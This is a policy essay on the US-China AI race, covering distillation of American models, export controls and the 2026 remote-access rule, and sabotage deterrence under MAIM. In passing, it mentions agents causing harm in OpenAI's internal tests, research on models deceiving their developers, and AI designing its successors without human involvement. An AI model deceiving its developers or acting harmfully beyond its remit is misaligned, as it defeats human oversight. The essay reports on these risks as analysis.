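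Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, shows why this is hard to settle. The agencies listed Anthropic's Fable 5 among the 18 American models that Moonshot had distilled for its K2 and K3 models. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected K3. Both could be right if Moonshot collected Fable 5's answers but had little time to use them. Traffic records show how much data a company collected, but not how much that data improved its model. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without the copied data, which only the Chinese companies could easily do.

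The most useful estimate of how much distillation matters comes from researchers at DeepSeek. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, relays a report by The Information that they discussed this internally in October and thought the American lead could grow from between three and six months to nine if distillation became impossible. In the catch-up model, halving total leakage would have roughly the same effect, which would make distillation a major channel but not the only one. The estimate is second-hand, but DeepSeek's researchers know their own training methods and had no obvious reason to mislead one another.

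Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects only a temporary setback for these labs if distillation ends. Independent developers would suffer most, since large technology companies have plenty of data from their own products. Anthropic hopes for a larger lead, of 12 to 24 months, because it also assumes tighter controls on chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic began policing distillation much more aggressively in September. But when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, it was only about two months behind. Moonshot could have collected its data before September, so this doesn't show that the crackdown failed. Models that Chinese developers train entirely after September will be a better test.

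### Defences and what they cost

Companies usually start by checking accounts. Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar prompts from coordinated accounts, and has tightened checks on the educational, start-up and security-research programmes that distillers most often exploited. But one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed distillation with ordinary requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. Stricter checks also inconvenience honest students and small companies.

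The US agencies suggested subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, without telling them. Chinese researchers say OpenAI and Anthropic already give suspicious accounts weaker answers, and that text from the two companies' models carries a statistical fingerprint. Customers whom a company wrongly suspects get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

A developer can also hide its model's reasoning and show only the answer. Google did this with Gemini, probably because it feared distillation, according to Interconnects. Distillers respond by asking the model to reconstruct its reasoning. Hiding the reasoning also deprives outside researchers of useful material, and some prominent early research on reasoning used Gemini's.

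Regional bans cost sales and are easy to get around. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but resellers provide access anyway. A company could go further and offer its best model only inside its own apps, with no way for other software to use it. Interconnects doubts that any leading developer would give up that business soon.

Delaying a release, or using a model only internally, protects it from distillation more reliably, because outsiders can't collect its answers. Anthropic took a middle course in April 2026 by giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. However, rivals have more reason to steal a model they can't reach in any other way. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model would also slow the leader's own researchers if it restricted who could handle the weights.

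Customers who can't buy the best model have cheaper alternatives. In July 2026, Anthropic charged $50 per million tokens of Fable's output, while Moonshot charged $15 for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek charged $0.87 for V4. Some businesses pay the higher price because Fable is better. If Anthropic sold only an older model, more businesses would probably switch to open-weight competitors, unless the government banned those models.

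### What secrecy hides

Secrecy that keeps methods from rivals can also hide accidents from everyone, and a rival that doesn't hear about an accident may repeat it. The AI Futures Project wants companies to share details of incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, but expects few to do so voluntarily because it isn't in their competitive interest.

Safety findings are harder to handle, because publishing them can reveal how a model works. Companies forced to publish all their safety research might avoid testing their newest methods for fear of leaking them, which would make the research less relevant. The AI Futures Project suggests publishing by default and letting outside auditors approve exceptions, such as code that would reveal a model's design. Withholding a finding about how models deceive their developers would give a company little advantage and could leave its rivals exposed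 to the same danger.

Outsiders can't test an unreleased model for faults unless the company gives them access, and governments may not know what it can do. Yet the model can cause harm before release, as the agents in OpenAI's internal tests did. The danger grows if the company uses the model to build its successor, because a hidden fault could affect the next model before outsiders have seen the first. A company that keeps its best model internal therefore needs to give auditors access to it, but each auditor is another person who might leak the company's secrets.

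### Racing with poor security

If a rival can steal whatever the leader builds, racing mainly helps the rival. The AI Futures Project warns that China could get superhuman AI right after American companies do, and thinks that slowing down while rapidly improving security might produce a larger lead in superhuman AI. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) similarly argues that leads gained by cutting safety rules disappear within months. Abiri's evidence is that a performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, but those figures date from early 2025, and an American lead of several months has persisted since.

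Defenders of racing can reply that security also improves during the race. An invented example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a dangerous level of ability is 12 units of progress away. The leader makes one unit a month at full speed, and the follower makes a quarter of a unit a month on its own. By stealing from the leader, the follower stays one month behind until the leader's security is good enough to stop the theft.

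| Leader's plan | Theft stops | Leader reaches the level | Follower reaches the level | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Month 18 | Month 12 | Month 13 | 1 month |
| Half speed | Month 18 | Month 24 | Month 32 | 8 months |
| Full speed, quicker security work | Month 9 | Month 12 | Month 25 | 13 months |

Working alone, the follower would need about four years to reach the dangerous level, but in the first case the leader's sprint brings it there in 13 months. Slowing down helps because security is ready before the leader reaches that level. The third case favours racing, at least for the size of the lead, so the argument for slowing down depends on whether good security can be ready in time if the leader goes at full speed. If American companies are as far from good security as the AI Futures Project believes, the first case is more realistic than the third.

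Slowing down also works only against a follower that makes little progress without copying. If the follower made half a unit of progress a month on its own, the half-speed plan would give the leader a lead of only one month. The follower's speed without copying depends largely on how many chips it has.

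## Export controls on chips

Good security stops a rival from copying, but it doesn't slow the rival's own research. A government can slow that research by limiting the chips the rival gets. The United States has tried to do this to China since October 2022 through export controls, which require sellers to get a licence before they ship certain chips and the tools to make them. Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers want, can refuse a buyer on its own, but the buyer can go to a middleman or a competitor.

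### From chips to capability

A developer divides its chips among training new models, running experiments, running AI systems that do research, and serving customers. With half as many chips, it has to cut back on at least one of these. A three-month training run would take about six months, unless the developer trained a smaller model instead. If it runs fewer experiments, it finds fewer improvements to its methods and gets less out of each remaining chip than it otherwise would have. Once AI does much of the research, having fewer chips also means the developer can run fewer AI systems to do it. If the developer can't serve all its customers, it also earns less money to buy chips.

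A developer with fewer chips can choose which uses to cut. A Chinese company could keep its training runs at full size and turn customers away, and for a while its models would score as well as before. Test scores are therefore a slow and unreliable guide to whether controls are working.

Export controls have the least effect on how many people use Chinese models, because most of the best ones are open-weight. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's advantage also gives Chinese models a way to spread. Controls can keep Moonshot from buying Nvidia's chips, but they don't stop an American cloud company from running Moonshot's model on its own chips.

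### Where a government can intervene

Companies such as Nvidia and Huawei design AI chips, and factories called foundries make them. The most important foundry company is TSMC, in Taiwan. Foundries print circuits with lithography machines. The most advanced of these machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which holds the model's weights. The chip has to read many of these weights for every word it produces, so if the memory is too slow, the chip is idle much of the time, even if its arithmetic is fast.

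| Control point | What the control blocks | Ways around it | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | Sales of chips above a performance threshold | Smuggling through third countries | Gradually, because old chips keep working |
| High-bandwidth memory | Memory for chips made in China | Stockpiles, domestic memory | When stockpiles run out |
| Chip-making tools | Machines for making advanced chips | Older machines, suppliers in other countries | Over years |
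| Foundry access | Chinese designers' orders at foreign foundries | Orders through front companies | Within months |
| Rented computing | Use of chips in data centres abroad | Hidden ownership, data centres the rules don't cover | As soon as access ends |

Controls on chipmaking tools could have the largest effect in the long run, because one machine makes chips for many years. They also depend most on allies. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical 2025 essay, describes Japan and the Netherlands as unwilling participants still resisting parts of the American rules. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* warns that if foreign suppliers' governments allow sales that Washington forbids, those suppliers can make the sales instead.

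### From the first controls to the H200 licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first rule on October 7, 2022. The rule covered advanced chips, chip-making equipment and supercomputers, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In October 2023 the bureau changed the performance thresholds. It also began requiring a licence for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. A third round in December 2024 added more chip-making tools and high-bandwidth memory.

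Nvidia designed new chips to stay within the limits. One of them, the H20, was useful mainly for running trained models. According to the Cairo Review, the United States banned its export to China in April 2025.

American policy then became less consistent. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips, but the Trump administration never enforced it. American companies also need a licence to export to anyone on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Entity List. In September 2025 the bureau extended this requirement to affiliates of listed companies, then suspended the change less than two months later as part of a trade truce with China. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), from the same bureau, keeps the change suspended until January 10, 2027.

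The largest relaxation came in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) let officials consider some chip exports to China case by case instead of presuming denial. The main beneficiary was Nvidia's H200, an older chip that was still better than any China could make in quantity. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, sellers had to serve American customers first and could ship to China at most half as much of a product as they had shipped for use in the United States. This allows large exports of a popular chip, but the limit stops rising once American customers move on to a newer one.

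### How many chips China gets anyway

Chinese developers gain access to restricted chips by smuggling them into China or renting time on them abroad. In one smuggling case that Anthropic cites, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

*No Red Flags*, by Nanos, Patel and Sherman of the firm SemiAnalysis (2026), estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of power for the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them. The estimate relies on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers.

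They also offer evidence from public trade statistics. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. If a Taiwanese server goes to China through Malaysia, China counts it as Taiwanese and Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia. China reports importing Taiwanese servers worth 75 times what Taiwan reports shipping there. Some of these are ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But those coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests that many contain AI chips. Nanos and colleagues put the value of the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

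$11 billion buys 27,500 servers at $400,000 each, or 220,000 chips if every server holds eight. Those chips would draw about 0.3 to 0.5 gigawatts. The public figures therefore account for only a fifth to a third of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate. The rest could come from earlier shipments and from chips re-exported from the United States, which Nanos and colleagues think are the largest source.

Chinese developers could legally rent chips abroad. American law restricted chip sales to Chinese-owned companies even outside China, as guidance from May 2026 confirmed (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese developer. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models this way in South-East Asia. American officials reportedly began mapping the practice after Moonshot's Kimi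 K3 drew attention to it (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

Chinese companies got as much as a quarter of their computing power through remote access to chips in other countries, most notably Malaysia, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026). ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post estimate that this access was equivalent to a million H100s in 2026 and would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If a million is a quarter of the total, Chinese companies had the equivalent of about four million H100s. Smuggled chips might then account for roughly another quarter. The sources may count differently, but their figures suggest that fully enforced controls could take away a large part of China's computing power.

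### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI. The rule makes four changes.

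- **Rented computing.** Sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if they know it will provide a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.
- **Diversion through third countries.** Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the shipment.
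- **Foundries.** Foundries and packaging companies must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip. The rule leaves designers from restricted countries fewer ways to rebut this, which makes it harder for them to have such chips made abroad.
- **The AI Diffusion Rule.** The bureau formally repeals it, including its unenforced controls on exporting model weights.

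Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the threshold for "significant" computing at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, far fewer than developers use to train a leading model. Data centres that work as a single system count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a large training run between two linked buildings.

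The rule also applies to chips already abroad. An owner that starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already doing so have until February 17, 2027, to get one. The bureau will review applications case by case, so it could approve many.

Some gaps remain. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, but the same chips can train a language model, so officials would have to check what each tenant uses them for. A company could also rent from many small, unconnected data centres, which wouldn't help much with a large training run but would let it serve customers. According to Nanos and colleagues, Chinese companies can also still build data centres in the United States and use them from China, because chips that never leave the country are not exports.

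In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass a bill restricting remote access, but as of May the Senate had not passed it. A law would be harder to undo than the bureau's rule, which a later administration could withdraw as easily as this one repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Megaspeed and the limits of enforcement

On November 23 the Commerce Department filed a rule adding Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, to the Entity List, along with six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the rule, which cites the "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. Sellers now need a licence to send them anything covered by American export rules, and officials will review applications with a presumption of denial.

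The department didn't say any of the seven had diverted chips, and Bot Mutiny found no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed. The company has called its business lawful, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Another of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, which denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips.

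The case shows how slowly enforcement can move. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, and the government put Megaspeed on the list 17 months after that. A seller can cut off a suspicious customer much faster than a government can, but Nvidia did so only after investigators had asked questions.

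Private companies have since gone further than the rules require. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that banks had paused loans for related projects. This caution makes the controls more effective, but it also hurts customers in those countries who have no connection to China.

### Two paths to 2030

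Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, compares two policies. Under a transactional policy, the United States lets Chinese companies rent computing through large American cloud companies. Under a strict policy, it enforces the remote-access rule, suppresses smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. For each policy, the table shows the projected ratio of US computing power to that of all Chinese companies, including what they use abroad.

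| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip-making grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium Group calculates that strict enforcement would double the 2027 ratio from 6 to 12 by halving China's computing power. This fits the rough estimate that about half of that power comes from rented and smuggled chips. A study that Anthropic cites found a similar ratio of 11.

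Strict enforcement reduces China's computing power in 2030 by about the same amount whether Chinese chip-making grows slowly or fast. If American computing power is 100 under both policies, moving from the transactional policy to the strict one cuts China's from 20 to 6 with slow growth and from 33 to 20 with fast growth. The ratio of American to Chinese computing power rises more with slow growth, from 5 to 17 instead of from 3 to 5, mostly because the same cut changes the ratio more when China's total is smaller. Fast growth in Chinese chip-making adds about as much computing power as strict enforcement removes, so by 2030 China's factories matter roughly as much as American policy.

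Rhodium Group thinks a muddled policy is more likely than either path, because President Trump fears Chinese retaliation and the influence of different advisers rises and falls.

### A compute ratio is not a capability ratio

Extra chips add less and less to AI progress, because research gets harder as it goes on and developers can't run all their experiments at once. The follower also learns from the leader. A country with 12 times the computing power therefore doesn't have AI that is 12 times as good, or a lead that is 12 times as long.

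The table below uses the catch-up model to give a rough idea of the difference. It assumes, as Gan does, that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, and it fixes the leakage rate at the value that produces a six-month lead when the compute ratio is 6.

| Compute ratio | Follower's own pace, as a share of the leader's | Lead once it settles | Catch-up time if the leader then halts |
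|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 4.3 months | 5.6 months |
| 5 | 45% | 5.6 months | 8.2 months |
| 6 | 41% | 6.0 months | 9.1 months |
| 12 | 29% | 7.2 months | 12.6 months |
| 17 | 24% | 7.7 months | 14.4 months |

Raising the ratio from 3 to 17 less than doubles the lead but makes the catch-up time about two and a half times as long. A follower with few chips can stay close by copying, but it struggles once there is nothing new to copy. Chip controls are therefore more useful to a leader that intends to pause than to one that only wants a larger lead.

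Even a follower that did no research of its own would trail by only about ten months in this model. If the model is roughly right, chip controls alone can't give the United States the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants, and the country would also have to reduce leakage. The table probably understates the effect of controls, though, because a follower with fewer chips can't make full use of what it copies, and because research will depend more on compute as AI does more of it.

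National totals also don't show how each country uses its chips. Suppose the United States has 12 times China's computing power, but four companies share it equally, while China gives all of its chips to one project. Each American company then has only three times as much computing power as its Chinese rival. If the American companies also use a larger share of theirs to serve customers, the gap in computing power for research is smaller still.

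*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the rich democracies as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing, but at parity with China in AI models. "Parity" seems too strong, since most estimates put the democracies several months ahead. Still, having six or seven times as much compute has so far given them only a modest lead in models.

The United States could also raise the ratio of American to Chinese chips by building more data centres at home. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes export controls and American growth as two halves of one strategy. Doubling America's chips would change the ratio as much as halving China's, but it would also bring dangerous capabilities closer.

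### Early effects and late ones

Controls on sales take time to work because the chips a country already has keep running. Suppose China has 100 units of computing power and would normally add 100 a year. If controls halve the additions, it has 125 units after six months instead of 150, or 17% less. After two years it has 200 instead of 300, or 33% less. Training and testing a model take several more months, so models released soon after a new control are weak evidence of its effect.

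Ending access to rented chips works faster. If Chinese companies really get a quarter of their computing power abroad, they could lose most of that quarter soon after the February deadline. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) cites experts who say tighter restrictions are already limiting access to chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out before the new rule took effect, so Chinese models from the second half of 2027 will be a much better test of the rule's effect.

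The main drawback of export controls comes later, as China builds factories to replace what it can't buy. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* finds that the policy dispute is largely about AI timelines. If AI can take over AI research in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, Chinese factories that open in 2032 will matter little, but if that takes another 15 years, those factories could matter more than anything the controls achieve this decade.

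### Will controls make China self-reliant?

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, argues that tighter controls would speed up China's progress towards self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American chips. Nvidia would also lose sales under tighter controls, so Huang has an interest in this conclusion.

Anthropic replies that China is failing to close the gap. An analysis of company plans found that Huawei's chips would provide 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China launched its main chip programmes years before the controls but still can't make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities or buy extreme-ultraviolet machines. David Feith testified in June 2026 that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and might be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

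These figures are good evidence that China can't replace American chips soon, but weaker evidence that controls aren't speeding up its progress toward doing so. If Nvidia's output doubled in 2027, Huawei's share would fall from 4% to 2% even if Huawei made just as much as before. If Nvidia's output tripled, the same fall would mean that Huawei's output had grown by half. The figures also leave out other Chinese chip makers.

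Anthropic has a commercial interest as well. Controls weaken its Chinese competitors and may also free up chips for American buyers, including Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal report made the same point about the chips that Chinese companies had been renting abroad.

The Chinese evidence is mixed. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that a halt in shipments of H200-generation chips is making some companies reconsider their plans. One analyst expects a long halt to speed up the switch to Chinese chips, which can already run many finished models. Another says advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck and concedes that America's lead in the best models could last for some time. China's largest foundry, SMIC, increased its capacity by about 10% in a year, although that figure includes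 simple chips that are no use for AI.

Rhodium Group's numbers allow a rough test of Huang's argument. If strict controls made Chinese chip-making grow quickly when it would otherwise have grown slowly, the ratio in 2030 would be 5 under either policy. Strict controls would still have given the United States a larger advantage in the years before. They would leave the United States worse off by 2030 only if they boosted Chinese production by more than the difference between Rhodium Group's two cases. Huang's argument becomes stronger after 2030, because the new factories would keep producing.

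Huang's alternative also depends on China's cooperation. Rhodium Group says Beijing is trying to do without American chips to drive self-reliance. A government that wants to avoid dependence could let its companies use American chips while its own industry catches up, then block the imports. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's efforts. If that is right, selling more chips would help Chinese developers now without making China any more dependent later.

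### Efficiency under scarcity

A shortage of chips gives developers a reason to use them more efficiently. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how DeepSeek introduced several techniques with its V3 model that made training and running models much cheaper. Critics of the controls took this as proof that developers no longer needed huge numbers of advanced chips.

Anthropic answers that better algorithms multiply computing power without replacing it. If a new technique makes every chip twice as productive and both countries adopt it, the ratio of their effective computing power doesn't change. Finding such techniques also takes experiments, which need chips. DeepSeek published many of its methods, so American developers with more chips could use them too. China would gain relative to the United States only if it kept its best techniques secret or if they worked mainly on weaker chips.

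But gains in efficiency do weaken controls that aim to keep a rival below a particular level of ability. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today and efficiency doubles every year. After three years, it would take 12,500. Controls can delay the rival from reaching that level, but they can't prevent it unless they become steadily tighter.

### Retaliation and lost sales

China has already retaliated. By May 2025, according to the Cairo Review, it had restricted exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which manufacturers need for products such as electric cars. Goujon and colleagues rate China as dominant in critical raw materials, so it can restrict them again. Retaliation also works as a deterrent, since the suspended rule on affiliates shows that Washington will give up part of its controls in return for relief.

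Tao reports that on November 17 China's commerce ministry objected that the remote-access rule interfered with normal trade and disrupted chip supply chains. Such an objection harms the United States far less than a halt to mineral exports would.

American and allied chip companies also lose revenue. The Cairo Review puts the cost at hundreds of billions of dollars across the industry and warns that it will cut research budgets. The loss is smaller while chips are scarce, because companies can sell to other customers instead of China. The January licence conditions, which put American customers first, make sense only if supply is limited. But the loss would grow if demand elsewhere fell. Chip equipment makers have fewer other buyers, and Chinese competitors that develop while the controls shield them from competition could later take sales from Nvidia in other countries.

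### Safety talks

The Cairo Review argues that controls have blocked progress towards international rules for AI safety. No such rules can work without China, and a government is unlikely to trust a partner that is trying to hold back its industry. Anthropic, by contrast, says that talks have the best chance when the United States has a large lead.

Neither side has strong evidence. A large lead gives the United States more to offer, such as access to chips, and makes an agreement less risky for it. But it could also convince China that any proposal to slow down is meant to keep China behind. Controls are useful in bargaining only if China believes the United States would relax them in return for something. The more firmly American politicians present them as permanent, the less China has to gain by cooperating on safety.

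The same controls could make an agreement possible, or make it less urgent for the United States. Rhodium Group describes the view of Anthropic and its allies that America can safely slow its own development only if China slows down too. On that view, chip controls could substitute for China's agreement to slow down, at least until China can make enough chips itself.

### Pressure on Taiwan

Taiwan makes the most advanced AI chips, mainly for American companies. The Cairo Review warns that China's leaders might act against Taiwan in a way they would not otherwise have considered if they came to believe those companies were close to human-level AI. Export controls add to this danger by cutting China off from TSMC's best chips. China then has less to lose from a war that stops production, and stopping production could set back the United States.

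Defenders of the controls can point out that a war over Taiwan would be ruinous for China whatever happened to the chips. China also had reasons to want the island long before AI became a concern. Some of the danger would remain even without the controls, because a China that feared losing the race would still know that American AI relied on a few factories about 100 miles from its coast.

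## Sabotage and the threat of it

Export controls limit what a rival can buy. A state could also damage what the rival already has, for instance by corrupting its training runs or destroying its data centres.

A state can sabotage a rival's AI project to win the race while continuing its own. It can also threaten sabotage so that nobody wins, and accept that others will treat its own projects the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a version of the second approach in 2023. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he wanted countries that had signed a moratorium on advanced AI to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

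The target may not be able to tell which of these a rival intends. In September 2026, Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official at a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, the report proposed considering strikes on Chinese data centres to keep China from reaching AGI. The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* notes that Stokes also called strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. A Chinese video on the portal Sina nevertheless presented the report as exposing America's "black hand".

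### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known plan for stopping anyone from winning is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers.

They argue that no great power will stand by while a rival tries to become the only owner of superintelligence. If the rival succeeds and keeps control of the AI, it could dominate everyone else. If it loses control, everyone is in danger anyway. Other states will therefore sabotage the project before it is finished, and a state that expects this has little reason to try. The sabotage would escalate in steps:

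1. Espionage, to find out how far the project has got.
2. Covert sabotage that degrades training runs.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres.
4. Physical attacks on data centres and the infrastructure they need.
5. Broader hostilities that threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Starting low gives the rival a chance to back down. It also lets the saboteur find out whether the milder steps are enough.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) lists several measures meant to keep this arrangement from turning into a war. States would discuss which projects would provoke sabotage, reach a shared understanding of the steps, and allow inspections so that each side could see what the other is building. They would also avoid hardening their projects so heavily that rivals could no longer disrupt them. The superpowers deliberately stayed vulnerable in a similar way during the Cold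 War, when they limited their missile defences under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 so that each could still retaliate.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) points out that MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. The prediction is that sabotage, or fear of it, will prevent any country from getting superintelligence alone. The recommendation is that countries should keep themselves open to sabotage because the alternatives are worse. Delaney treats these as separate questions, since states might sabotage each other whether or not anyone thinks it wise.

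The name MAIM deliberately echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, but nuclear deterrence prevents attacks because each side could retaliate, whereas under MAIM a state attacks first, before the rival has done anything to it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that this reverses the logic of the Cold War. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and say critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of retaliation. That answers the complaint that MAIM is a poor copy of nuclear deterrence, but it also makes the long nuclear peace weak evidence that MAIM would work.

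### When a state would strike

Whether a state attacks depends on what it expects to lose otherwise. Write $q$ for the chance that the rival's project succeeds if left alone, $L$ for how much the state would lose in that case, and $p$ for the chance that an attack prevents it. The attack itself costs $C$, and with probability $w$ it leads to a war that costs $W$. Attacking is better than doing nothing if

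$$q\,p\,L > C + wW$$

Suppose a state counts being dominated by its rival as a loss of 100 and puts the chance of that at 30%. An attack has a 50% chance of preventing it, but brings a certain loss of 2 and a 10% risk of a war that would mean a loss of 150. The attack's expected benefit is 15 and its expected loss is 17, so the state holds back. If the race speeds up and the chance of being dominated rises to 50%, the expected benefit rises to 25, which is more than the expected loss.

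But the state could also wait. Suppose that in a year it will know for certain whether the rival's project is going to succeed, and could then choose to attack only if it is. The value of waiting depends on how likely an attack is to work by then. The table compares a case where an attack's chance of working stays at 50% with one where it drops to 20%, perhaps because the rival is moving its chips underground.

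| Rival's chance of success | Chance that an attack works in a year | Gain from attacking now | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | −2 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 50% | 8 | 16.5 |
| 30% | 20% | −2 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 20% | 8 | 1.5 |

The state attacks now only in the bottom row, where the race is fast and the window is closing. If the race is fast but the window stays open, the state does better to wait and find out whether an attack is necessary. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a state that can still see and reach a rival's project has less reason to panic.

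The risk of war can also make an attack not worthwhile, which in the bottom row happens once that risk exceeds about 15%. For China and the United States, which both have nuclear weapons, a leader might well put the risk higher. Rendall and colleagues still think a state might run that risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if it could see that the rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion.

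Governments act on what they believe these quantities to be, so one that wrongly thinks its rival is about to succeed has the same reason to attack as one that is right. MAIM therefore depends heavily on what states can find out about each other.

### Can rivals see the project?

Large AI projects are hard to hide because training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, in data centres that are too big and give off too much heat to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most laboratories is "remarkably lax", so a determined state could learn a lot about these projects.

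Seeing a data centre is easier than knowing what it is doing, though. Even METR, with access to internal data and staff, could only roughly estimate how much faster Anthropic's research had become. A foreign intelligence agency would usually have worse evidence, and might have to decide on that basis whether to risk a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes poor visibility its main objection to MAIM. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which also published the reply to the critics.)

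MIRI favours an international halt to frontier AI development. Its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that states have to detect and stop a forbidden project faster than its owner can secretly finish it. If detection takes four months and preparing a response takes two, they can stop a secret project only if it would take more than six months. Countries could lengthen the time a project needs by dismantling data centres, as they once scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty. But AI that can automate AI research could shorten it drastically, even with few chips, and countries might then have to delete such systems and prove that they had done so.

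Barnett and Scher also point out that the arrangement needs security strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival states to spy on AI projects. A leader that wants to protect its lead, however, has to keep those states out too, because a spy who can see a project may also be able to copy it.

Better protection against theft could give a follower more reason to sabotage the leader. A state that can steal the leader's models may feel safe enough staying a few months behind. If it can no longer copy them, and export controls keep it from buying the chips to compete on its own, sabotage may look like the only way to avoid being dominated. Delaney adds that theft may not reassure a state with too few chips to use what it steals.

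### Is there a clear red line?

Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation with no human involvement. If a laboratory switched from human researchers to AI overnight, the change would be unambiguous. So far, the change has been more gradual. AI's share of Anthropic's research work grew over several months of 2026, and no step in that rise was an obvious signal for a foreign government to act.

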